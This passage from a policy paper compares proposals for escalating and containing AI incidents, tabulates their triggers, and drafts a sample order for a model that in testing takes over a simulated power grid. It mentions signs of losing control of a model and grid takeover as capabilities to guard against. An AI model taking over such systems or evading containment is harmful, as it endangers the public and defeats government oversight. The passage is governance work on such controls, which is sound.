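Gomez and colleagues justify escalation before harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is highly likely if nobody acts, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. The second condition is too strict for a notification. If telling other governments has almost no downside and the possible loss is huge, a low probability is enough. The condition suits responses with large downsides better, such as shutting down a widely used model.

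| Proposal | What triggers a response | What happens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega | Any event that weakens a claim in the developer's security case | Report within 24 hours, then containment if needed | A vague case gives little to report |
| Somani and colleagues | Agreed signs that people are losing control of a model | Rehearsed escalation and fast containment | Governments still have to agree on the signs |
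| Chinese guidelines and voluntary framework | Four severity levels for incidents; yellow and red lines for capabilities | Stronger safeguards, then possible limits on development or release | The capability lines are voluntary |
| Gomez and colleagues | Three automatic triggers, or severe harm that spreads across borders | International escalation or an alert | No single organisation has all the data |

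Officials also have to be able to measure triggers under pressure. Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's rules on computer failures at banks, which use figures such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 of losses. An official can check these much faster than they can determine whether an AI system has infringed fundamental rights. Thresholds set very high can miss serious harm. A breach that harmed 10,000 people psychologically could fall below California's thresholds for a catastrophe, which are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

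Governments could combine parts of these proposals in a single order that also answers Alexander's question from 1976. Suppose AISI finds that a new model can take over the control system of a simulated power grid. The order might say:

1. The developer limits the model to approved users for 21 days. The limit then expires unless the minister renews it and publishes the reasons.
2. A second team, with its own test environment, repeats the test within 14 days.
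3. If the second team can't reproduce the result and finds no fault in its own test, the limit ends early.
4. If it does reproduce the result and the developer has no working safeguard, the minister suspends the model for 30 days and informs allied governments.
5. If anyone uses the model against a real power grid, the suspension begins immediately, without waiting for the second test.
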